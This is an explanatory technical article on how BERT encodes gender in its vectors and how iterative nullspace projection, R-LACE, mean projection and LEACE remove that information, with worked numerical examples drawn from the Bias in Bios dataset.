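# Gender subspaces in BERT: using repeated linear classifiers to study how gender in text is encoded

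## What does it mean for BERT to encode gender?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers. These numbers carry information about gender. A simple statistical classifier can use the numbers for a short biography to predict, better than chance, whether it describes a woman or a man. Researchers train such classifiers to locate this information in the numbers. Each classifier picks out one direction in the space of all possible lists, and several directions together make up a gender subspace. Much of this work started as an attempt to remove gender from language models so that, for example, software for sorting job applications could not act on it. Researchers also use the same tools to study what the models have learned from text.

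### BERT and its vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Texts are first split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The training software picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and adjusted the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The text had no gender labels, but encoding gender can help the model make these predictions. For example, the missing word in "the nurse took off ___ coat" is easier to predict if the model has encoded the nurse's gender from the surrounding text.

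The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers. Each token's representation is a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Every layer recomputes it by mixing in information from the other tokens, so the word "nurse" gets a different representation in every sentence. BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token.

BERT is still in use, although it looks dated beside chatbots because it produces vectors rather than prose. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues observed in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) that search and text classification systems often run on the original BERT, largely because such models need little compute to process many documents.

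BERT produces at least seventy vectors for a biography of seventy words, but a classifier of whole texts takes a single vector as input. Researchers usually either average the token vectors or use the vector of the CLS token, an artificial token at the start of every input. BERT was trained to use the CLS vector to predict whether one sentence followed another. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested both options against human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Averaged BERT vectors had a mean correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, and CLS vectors had 0.29. Averaged GloVe vectors, which are an older kind and do not vary with context, had a higher correlation than either, at 0.61.

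*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) represented biographies by BERT's last-layer CLS vector without fine-tuning, a choice that shaped much later work. This choice is easier to defend for a gender classifier than for a similarity score, because a similarity score compares all 768 numbers at once, while a classifier can put its weight on the numbers that help and ignore the rest. But results on CLS vectors may not hold for averages of token vectors.

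How strongly BERT encodes gender also depends on the layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how much each layer's vectors help compress the gender labels of biographies. Compression is greater when a classifier can extract gender from few examples. BERT-base showed no compression in its initial layers. In all the models they tried, compression fell through the middle layers, at one point below that of an untrained network with random weights, and then rose to its maximum in the last layer.

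### Directions, projections and subspaces

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the representations of a finished model to predict some property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple, and it is. BERT itself stays frozen. The classifier has one weight for each of the 768 numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. That total is the dot product:

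w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The weights w also form a vector in the same space as the texts, whose direction is the gender direction of this classifier.

In a three-dimensional example, suppose a biography of a woman has the vector a = (3, 1, 2), a biography of a man has b = (−1, −2, 2), and training has produced the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Then w · a = 2.6 and w · b = −2.2, so a threshold of zero separates the two.

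The projection of a on w is the part of a that lies along w. It equals w multiplied by the dot product, which is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0). Subtracting this from a leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), and the same operation on b leaves (0.32, −0.24, 2). Both remainders have a dot product of zero with w, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

The remainders still differ, though. A new classifier with the direction v = (0.8, −0.6, 0), at right angles to w, scores them 1.8 and 0.4, so a threshold of 1 separates them again. The combinations of w and v form a plane, a two-dimensional subspace. Removing everything in that plane turns both biographies into (0, 0, 2), so no classifier of any kind could tell them apart.

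A line can always separate two points, so a direction is evidence that BERT encodes gender only if it also separates biographies that were not used in training. Removing a few directions also doesn't make the representations of real texts identical. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore set the more modest goal of linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than by always guessing the most common label. BERT encodes gender linearly when its representations don't meet this condition. The definition covers only what an outside classifier can extract, so it leaves open whether BERT's own predictions depend on the same information.

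### The kinds of gender in a text

A classifier will use any feature of a text that correlates with the gender label, and ordinary English has many such features. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, borrow distinctions from sociolinguistics that help to tell these features apart.

Pronouns carry referential gender because they point to a particular person, as in *She graduated from Lehigh University.* Titles and gendered nouns carry lexical gender, which belongs to the word itself, as in *Mrs. Booth chaired the meeting.* *Every son loves his parents* is a more unusual example of lexical gender, because its gendered noun and pronoun don't refer to anyone in particular.

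First names are a less dependable sign of gender. Most English readers will take Nancy for a woman in *Nancy has years of experience in patient support*. But Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and many Chinese and Turkish first names are neutral (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*).

Text also carries social gender, the expectations that people attach to roles and topics. Many speakers who hear *My cousin is a librarian* infer that the cousin is a woman, although no word in the sentence is gendered. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) lists the words that Wikipedia uses disproportionately in biographies of each gender. "Cooking", "modelling" and "romantically" lean towards women, while "finance", "presiding" and "ordained" lean towards men. The women's list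 also includes "steamed", "towed" and "aground", presumably because writers call ships "she". A classifier trained on such text will learn to associate these ship-related words with women, as well as the stereotypes.

Grammatical gender is a matter of agreement between words. In the Spanish *La mesa está limpia* ("The table is clean"), the noun for table is feminine, so the adjective is too, though the sentence says nothing about a person's gender. English has little or no grammatical gender. In languages that have it, it affects the word vectors. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, cite earlier work on German and Italian in which nouns of the same grammatical gender lay closer together than their English translations did. Their own example is the Dutch *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"), where the pronoun is feminine but the occupation is stereotypically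 male. In the Dutch BERT they trained, the pronoun often did not move the word for plumber to the female side.

It also matters whose gender is meant. Dinan and colleagues distinguish between the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who produced it. For example, *Hey, John, I'm Jane!* has a male addressee and a female speaker. The writer's gender is harder to predict than the subject's and can involve several distinct signals. In one large language model, the probes in *It's How You Ask* (2026) recovered gendered writing style with over 96% accuracy, but the gender of a sign-off name with at most 72%. Studies of BERT usually use biographies, which are labelled with the gender of the person written about.

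### Bias in Bios

Most of those biographies come from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built for *Bias in Bios*. They searched sixteen crawls of the public web from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. Later studies use slightly fewer because some of the pages are no longer online.

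The occupations are accountant, architect, attorney, chiropractor, comedian, composer, dentist, dietitian, DJ, filmmaker, interior designer, journalist, model, nurse, painter, paralegal, pastor, personal trainer, photographer, physician, poet, professor, psychologist, rapper, software engineer, surgeon, teacher and yoga teacher. In the version of *Bias in Bios* that LabHC distributes, professors make up 29.8% of the biographies and rappers 0.35%. Of all the biographies, 53.9% are about men and 46.1% are about women, so a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 53.9% of the time.

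The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography, leaving out the first sentence because it reveals the occupation. Each biography also has a binary gender label, which is based on pronouns, not first names, according to Microsoft's notes to the code. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the label as likely self-identified because people tend to write their own biographies in the third person. They concede that they cannot be sure who wrote the biographies, and that a binary label erases anyone who does not fit it.

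Under the labelling rule, an unedited biography contains words that reveal its gender label, so a probe can score well by detecting only "she". A high score of that kind is not evidence that BERT associates nursing with women.

For this reason there is a scrubbed version, without the subject's name and without *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*. To test what gender information remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues drew equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so that the occupation could not reveal the gender. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of words was right 65.5% of the time and a small neural network 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither classifier was BERT. The network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". So part of what survived was lexical gender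 that the list of deletions had missed, not stereotype. This includes "husband", which refers to a man but marks a biography of a woman. Cao and Daumé, who deleted gender cues from text for a different purpose, concluded that one can list pronouns, titles and gendered nouns but cannot remove social cues, because these "can exist anywhere".

The dataset also comes with a standard measure of harm, the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognises their true profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, using unedited text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on the classifier would have made the imbalance worse.

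### One direction from word pairs

The idea of a gender direction is older than BERT. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec, which gives every word one fixed vector, here of 300 numbers learned from Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, woman and man, and daughter and son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences did not all point the same way, partly because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. So they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they took it as the gender direction.

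Projecting a word onto such a direction gives it a gender score. When the direction was the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. The scores correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the projection from every word that ought to be neutral. They then adjusted the gendered pairs so that "nurse", for example, was equally close to "he" and "she".

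Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that subtracting the gender direction from word vectors leaves much of the gender information in place. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words by the original scores, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and clustered the corrected vectors into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on the corrected vectors of 1,000 words also recovered the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy. This is possible because subtracting one direction barely changes the distances among neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction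 is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

This result has two limits. The "gender" that Gonen and Goldberg recovered is each word's original score on the he–she direction, so strictly they showed that the rest of the space duplicates that score. Their classifier could also draw curved boundaries, so we can't tell whether the leftover information lay along other directions or in a more complicated shape.

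A year later, Ravfogel and colleagues answered much of this question using GloVe vectors. Initially, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After they removed ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs, a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy. They then tried iterative nullspace projection (INLP), their method of removing directions that successive classifiers learn from labelled data. Removing ten directions this way instead reduced accuracy to 54.4%. Much of the gender information that the word pairs missed was therefore encoded linearly.

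## How do repeated classifiers produce a gender subspace?

In the three-number example, removing one gender direction left a second one that still separated the two biographies. On real data, INLP trains a gender classifier, removes the classifier's direction from every vector, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier can no longer predict gender. The removed directions together span the gender subspace.

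### The procedure

INLP needs a set of vectors, one for each biography or word, and a gender label for each vector. In Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm, each round has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
2. Divide the classifier's weight vector by its own length, which gives a vector w of length 1. The classifier's threshold plays no further part.
3. Compute the projection matrix P = I − wwᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and wwᵀ is the square table of all products of two entries of w.
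4. Multiply every vector in the dataset by P.

The next round starts from the projected vectors. The rounds end when a new classifier is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label (the majority baseline).

Multiplying x by P gives x − (w · x)w, the same subtraction as before. For w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the rows of P are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the woman's biography a = (3, 1, 2) by this matrix gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), the same result as the subtraction by hand.

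After the projection, every vector has a dot product of zero with w. The vectors with this property form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. In BERT-base, the nullspace of one gender classifier has 767 dimensions. The projected vectors still have 768 numbers, but they no longer vary along w, so a new classifier can succeed only by using other directions.

### Why the directions are at right angles

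For a two-label attribute such as binary gender, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. The proof depends on how a linear classifier is trained. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in small steps, each of which adds a multiple of a training vector. If the weights start at zero, the final weight vector is therefore a sum of multiples of training vectors.

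The first round removes each training vector's component along the first direction, w₁, so all the vectors used in the second round are orthogonal to w₁. The second direction, w₂, is a sum of multiples of these vectors, so it is also orthogonal to w₁. By the same argument, each later direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

The weights have to start at zero because no training vector has a component along w₁, so training would never change any component the starting weights had in that direction. The proof also assumes a convex loss, meaning an error measure without false minima where training could get stuck. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifiers for INLP, both have convex losses.

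Orthogonality also makes the projections easy to combine. Multiplying the first two gives

(I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₂ · w₁)w₂w₁ᵀ

and the last term is zero when the directions are orthogonal. The order of the projections then makes no difference, and applying the product twice has the same effect as applying it once.

If the classifiers' directions aren't orthogonal, a later round can reintroduce a component along a direction that an earlier round removed. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (0, 1). Removing w₁ leaves x unchanged, since x has no component along it. Removing w₂ then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along w₁.

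Rounding errors can also build up over hundreds of multiplications. Ravfogel and colleagues' software therefore doesn't multiply the projections. It relies on a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel, which for single directions reads

N(w₁) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ)

The left side is the set of vectors in every classifier's nullspace, and the right side is the set of vectors that the summed matrix maps to zero. These sets are the same because the dot product of x with the summed matrix times x is (w₁ · x)² + … + (wₙ · x)², and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. After each round, the software adds the new wwᵀ to the sum and recomputes the projection from it. The result is a true projection even when the conditions of the proof fail.

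Some later researchers multiply the projections anyway. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, reproduced one such procedure on artificial data with four dimensions. With a true projection, the number of dimensions removed and the number kept add up to the total. Here the combined matrix appeared to remove four dimensions while still keeping about two.

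### How far a projection moves the vectors

Multiplying every vector by zero would also remove gender, along with everything else. An orthogonal projection is much gentler, because it moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on how much one round can change the distance between two vectors x and y. If d is the distance before the projection and d′ the distance after it, then

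(d − d′)² ≤ (w · x − w · y)²

The projection can't shrink the distance between two vectors x and y by more than the difference between their scores on the gender direction w. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the difference between x and y has one part along w and one part at right angles to it, and the projection deletes only the first.

The two biographies from the earlier example, (3, 1, 2) and (−1, −2, 2), are 5 apart. Their scores on w are 2.6 and −2.2, a difference of 4.8. After the projection they are 1.4 apart, consistent with 4.8² + 1.4² = 5². The distance fell by 3.6, which is within the limit of 4.8. Two biographies with equal scores would have stayed the same distance apart.

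The limit applies to a single round, and the losses add up over repeated rounds. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) points out that the vectors get shorter each time INLP removes a new direction in which they have a component, so enough rounds reduce them to zero.

### The gender subspace and the gender share

INLP yields two matrices. The final P keeps the part of a vector that is orthogonal to all the gender directions, and its complement, P_R = I − P, keeps the part that P removes. P projects onto the nullspace, which *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) calls the gender-neutral subspace. P_R projects onto the rowspace, which the paper calls the gender subspace.

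Suppose two rounds produce the directions w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1), and a text has the vector x = (2, 1, 2). The dot product of x with each direction is 2, so its projections on w₁ and w₂ are (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Adding them gives the gender part, P_R x = (1.2, 1.6, 2). Subtracting that from x leaves the neutral part, Px = (0.8, −0.6, 0).

The gender subspace is strictly the span of the individual directions, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe it as their "union". For two directions, the span is the plane that contains both lines. The gender part of x lies in this plane but on neither line, so it is not in the union, which contains only the points on the two lines.

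The gender share measures how much of a vector lies in the gender subspace. It is the length of the gender part divided by the length of the whole vector:

gender share = ‖P_R x‖ / ‖x‖

In the example, the gender part has length √8, or about 2.83, and x has length 3, so the gender share is about 0.94. The share is 0 when a vector has no component in the gender subspace and 1 when it lies entirely inside it. Ravfogel and colleagues used this ratio to rank the words in a vocabulary from most to least gendered.

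A gender share is hard to interpret unless you know how many dimensions the subspace has. If a vector points in a random direction, a subspace with k of the space's d dimensions will contain about √(k/d) of the vector's length. That is about 0.82 for two dimensions out of three and 0.62 for 300 out of BERT's 768, so a share of 0.6 in a 300-dimensional subspace of BERT's space would be unremarkable. The share also has no sign, so a text about a woman and a text about a man can have the same share.

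The two matrices have uses beyond gender. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) had already applied both to multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages, to separate the part of a vector that identifies the language from the rest. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, ran INLP on two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to look for subspaces that encode a persona in the prompt, such as an assistant that answers in Chinese. They then multiplied the persona part of each vector by a chosen number and added back the rest. Multiplying by 0 removes the persona part, multiplying by 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and multiplying by 2 doubles the persona part.

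Linear classifiers of the kind used in INLP training fail to predict gender in the "gender-neutral subspace", but other classifiers may still succeed. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues note in *nullspace projection* (2020), the page that distributes their code, that users should not treat the resulting vectors as "gender-neutral embeddings". The term "gender subspace" needs similar caution, because P_R keeps everything that a text encodes along the subspace's directions, including things that merely accompany gender in the training data.

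### The test on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "he" on the he–she direction, the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral ones. They set aside 30% of these words for testing and ran 35 rounds with an SVM as the classifier.

The 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning test words from 100% to 49.3%, about what guessing would give. Ravfogel and colleagues also sorted the most strongly gendered words into two clusters without using labels. The overlap between clusters and genders fell from 100% before the rounds to 0.31% after them. In Gonen and Goldberg's experiment, subtracting a single direction had left such clusters largely intact.

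Ravfogel and colleagues found that ten INLP rounds worked better than ten hand-picked directions, and took this as evidence that language encodes gender in many subtle ways that people would struggle to list. But the comparison may have favored INLP. The SVM had three classes (male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral) with one weight vector each, so if the ten-round run used the same SVM, it could have removed up to thirty directions. INLP also learned its directions from the same kind of labels used in the test, while the hand-picked directions came from word pairs. The result is therefore good evidence that ten word pairs miss much of the linear information about these labels, but weaker evidence that every learned direction has its own meaning.

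The nearest neighbours of "Robert" had been "Richard", "William" and "James", but afterwards the nearest was "Pattinson", as in the actor Robert Pattinson. "Sophia" moved from "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" to "Hagia", as in Hagia Sophia, the Istanbul landmark. Words without an obvious gender mostly kept their neighbours, such as "installed", which was still closest to "install" and "installing".

Some gender associations survived INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original leaning fell from 0.852 before INLP to 0.734 afterwards. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, also recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

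Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised to find that, after INLP, the similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity. The correlation on one standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiments and got the same improvement by removing random directions after a few targeted ones. The improvement therefore had little to do with gender, and other changes that follow many rounds of INLP may also come from the number of directions removed, regardless of what they encode.

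### The classifier, the layer and the pooling

Researchers have to make several choices before they can run INLP on a language model, and a different choice can give a different subspace. These are the main runs so far:

| Source | Vectors | Classifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | GloVe, single words | SVM with three classes | 35 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | FastText word vectors, summed over a biography | SVM | 150 |
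| Ravfogel and colleagues | BERT-base, CLS vector of the last layer | SVM | 300 |
| Gonen and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, average of last-layer tokens | SVM | 100 |
| Malik and ElSherief | Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, average of prompt tokens | Logistic regression | Until accuracy nears chance |

The type of classifier matters because different classifiers draw different boundaries through the same data. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest points on either side. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that its direction therefore depends mainly on the points at the outer edge of each class, while most points lie further inside and have little or no influence. Once the SVM's direction is removed, no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but the points further inside may still be easy to separate. This is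 one reason INLP needs many rounds, usually 10 to 15 according to Haghighatkhah and colleagues. In their own tests, a single projection along the difference between the two class averages was enough.

The gender subspace is also specific to one layer. Each layer of BERT recomputes the 768 numbers, so a direction learned in layer 12 may not mean the same thing in layer 6. The BERT projection that Ravfogel and colleagues released is for the CLS vector in layer 12, and they derived it from the biographies alone.

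Pooling, the step that turns many token vectors into one, affects where researchers can apply the subspace afterwards. Projecting an average of vectors gives the same result as projecting each vector and then averaging. A subspace learned from averages can therefore be applied consistently to individual tokens, and Malik and ElSherief apply theirs to every token of a prompt. The CLS vector is not an average of the other token vectors, so a subspace learned from it lacks this relationship to them. Even with averages, a direction that separates whole biographies may be barely detectable in any one word.

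### Keeping profession out of the gender directions

Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies. Most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men, so a gender classifier can gain accuracy by detecting whether someone is a nurse. The direction it learns then contains some information about profession, which the projection also removes.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. They consider vectors in which some numbers encode only gender and others only profession, and the gender numbers alone are enough for perfect classification. A classifier that maximises its margin will still use the profession numbers if they help to separate the points nearest the boundary.

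Four people described by two numbers each, the first for gender and the second for profession, are enough to illustrate the problem:

| Person | Gender number | Profession number |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 |

The direction (1, 0), which uses gender alone, classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest points are 1 away from the boundary. The slanted direction (0.71, 0.71) also classifies everyone correctly, and all four points are 1.41 away. Training an SVM will produce the slanted direction because it leaves a wider margin, even though it gives profession as much weight as gender.

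Removing the slanted direction moves the female nurse and the male surgeon to the same point, (0, 0), so no classifier can tell their professions apart. The female surgeon ends up at (2, −2) and the male nurse at (−2, 2), so their genders are still easy to distinguish. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on real and synthetic text data, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task when that task was more strongly correlated with the unwanted attribute.

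For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this problem by picking one profession at random in each round, training the gender classifier only on people in that profession, and then projecting the whole dataset. The two nurses in the example have the same profession number, so it can't help distinguish their genders, and the SVM chooses (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves both nurses at (0, 1) and both surgeons at (0, −1), with their professions intact.

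Even when no linear classifier can predict gender better than chance across a whole dataset, one trained only on the dataset's nurses may still do so. Training classifiers within professions was introduced to address this, and it pushes INLP towards removing gender inside each profession as well.

The remedy is partial because topics within a profession, such as a surgeon's speciality, can still act as proxies for gender. Some professions also have few biographies. Rappers account for only about 900 of the 255,710 training biographies, and the classifier has 768 weights to fit, so the direction it learns is likely to be quite noisy.

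### Testing and stopping

To test their classifiers on unseen texts, Ravfogel and colleagues split the biographies into 65% for training, 10% for development (decisions such as when to stop) and 25% for testing. Gonen and colleagues also used different types of classifier for the two steps, with SVMs to find the directions and logistic regression to check the result. On English biographies, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 99.3% to 53.7%, the majority baseline. Jin and colleagues were stricter still with image features, learning the directions from one part of the data, training a new classifier on a second and scoring it on a third.

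There is no standard rule for when to stop. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) continued until the latest classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the majority baseline on the development data. Gonen and colleagues used 100 rounds for every language, even where fewer were enough, to keep the subspaces the same size. Ravfogel and colleagues call their number of rounds somewhat arbitrary and describe a trade-off in which extra rounds can remove more of the unwanted attribute but also lose other information.

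The number of rounds varies even with a fixed rule. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated Elazar and colleagues' removal of detailed part-of-speech information from BERT. They needed 17 rounds instead of the original 13, and they attribute such differences to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights.

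The number of directions can also be misleading for attributes with many labels. In another run, which removed grammatical relations with 41 labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 738 directions, but the data lost only 425 dimensions, so many of the directions must have overlapped. Binary gender avoids this problem because each round adds a single direction at right angles to the rest.

The number of rounds also depends on how the vectors encode the information, as Jin and colleagues prove with an artificial case. Suppose that a label depends only on a number S, and that N is unrelated noise. If the vectors have the form (S, N), a least-squares classifier finds the direction (1, 0), and one round removes everything about the label. Vectors of the form (S + N, N) contain the same information, since subtracting the second number from the first recovers S. The classifier does this subtraction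 with a direction proportional to (1, −1). But removing this direction leaves (1, 1), along which the vectors still vary with S + 2N. That sum is correlated with the label, so INLP needs a second round, even though the label depends on only one number.

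## How many directions does gender take up, and is any of it nonlinear?

The number of INLP rounds doesn't measure how many dimensions gender occupies, because it depends on which directions the classifiers pick. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in a row on the biographies, and Gonen and colleagues trained 100 on multilingual BERT. The 2020 paper concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. Within three years, three other methods hid gender from linear classifiers by removing a single direction, which doesn't contradict the INLP results.

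### Removing gender with one direction

Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes the direction from the average vector of one gender to the average vector of the other. On GloVe word vectors, one projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) revised their own earlier conclusion. Their new method, R-LACE, trains a classifier and a projection against each other. The researchers fix the number of directions to remove, which can be as low as one. Training then alternates between a small update to the classifier's weights, to predict gender better from the projected vectors, and a small update to the projection, to make those predictions worse. INLP does not include the second update. The final projection leaves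 even the best linear classifier close to guessing.

The researchers ran the R-LACE tests on CLS vectors from frozen BERT, after using principal component analysis to reduce the vectors from 768 dimensions to 300. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.52% accuracy.

| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| 1, by R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% |
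| 100, by R-LACE | 52.77% | 77.28% |
| 1, by INLP | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.21% | 71.94% |

Removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender and lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender, which lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Removing 100 directions with R-LACE lowered it by only 1.9 points, so the number of directions doesn't explain INLP's larger loss. A more likely reason is that the directions INLP removed carried more information about profession, the problem Kumar and colleagues had described.

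The pattern was similar in a BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, while removing one with INLP reduced it only to 93.5%.

### Why equal averages hide gender

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that representations linearly guard gender if and only if the average vectors for women and men are equal, which explains why one direction can be enough.

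The "if" part holds because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum. Its average score over all women therefore equals its score for the women's average vector, and likewise for men. If the two average vectors coincide, the average scores do too, whatever the weights. The classifier could still give different people different scores, but with a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, this never gives a lower expected loss than giving everyone the average score (Jensen's inequality).

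For the "only if" part, suppose the averages differ. If a classifier gives everyone the same score, adjusting its weights slightly in the direction from the men's average to the women's raises the women's average score relative to the men's. A small enough adjustment reduces the error, so some linear classifier does better than a constant.

With two labels, there is only one difference between the averages, and projecting it out makes them equal. An attribute with more labels needs at most one fewer direction than it has labels. Belrose and colleagues' method took out 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information with 18 tags from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP took out 360, and a classifier was still more accurate than the majority baseline.

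The figure of one direction comes from labeling every biography as either female or male. Any two-valued label, such as whether a biography mentions a city, would give the same figure, so the result is not a discovery about gender in BERT.

The theorem is also slightly weaker than the plain definition of linear guardedness, because it covers convex losses and not accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier gives three women the scores −1, −1 and 2, and three men the scores 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression trained on these scores would learn a weight of zero. Yet a rule that labels every negative score as a woman's is right for four of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still help tell which of two people is the woman when the group averages are equal. Tests with logistic regression or a linear SVM are unlikely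 to reveal this remaining information, because both classifiers have convex losses.

### Why INLP needs more rounds

A good classifier can give the wrong direction to remove. For example, suppose each person is represented by two numbers, and the women's average minus the men's average is (1, 1). Within each gender, the two numbers are uncorrelated, and their variances are 1 and 4, respectively.

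The second number is noisier, so the best linear classifier gives it less weight. It divides each part of the difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (1, 1/4), the same direction as (4, 1). Removing this direction changes the difference between the averages to

(1, 1) − (5/17)(4, 1) ≈ (−0.18, 0.71)

The group averages still differ after the first round, so a second classifier can predict gender better than chance. If the numbers follow bell curves and the groups are equally large, the best possible accuracy falls from 71% to 57%. A second round hides gender completely, but only because it removes the last dimension and leaves every vector at zero.

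Projecting along (1, 1) instead leaves no difference between the averages. The best linear classifier does no better than chance on the one dimension that remains.

In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the direction INLP removes first usually differs from the one direction whose removal would be enough, so INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. The two directions coincide if the numbers in the vectors are uncorrelated and have the same variance. BERT's vectors must be far from that case, because removing the first INLP direction barely changed the gender accuracy.

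LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, uses both directions from the example. It scores a vector along the classifier's direction, (4, 1), and then subtracts enough of the difference between the averages, (1, 1), to bring that score to zero. The vector (1, 0) scores 4 and the difference (1, 1) scores 5, so LEACE subtracts 4/5 of (1, 1). This leaves (0.2, −0.8), whereas mean projection leaves (0.5, −0.5).

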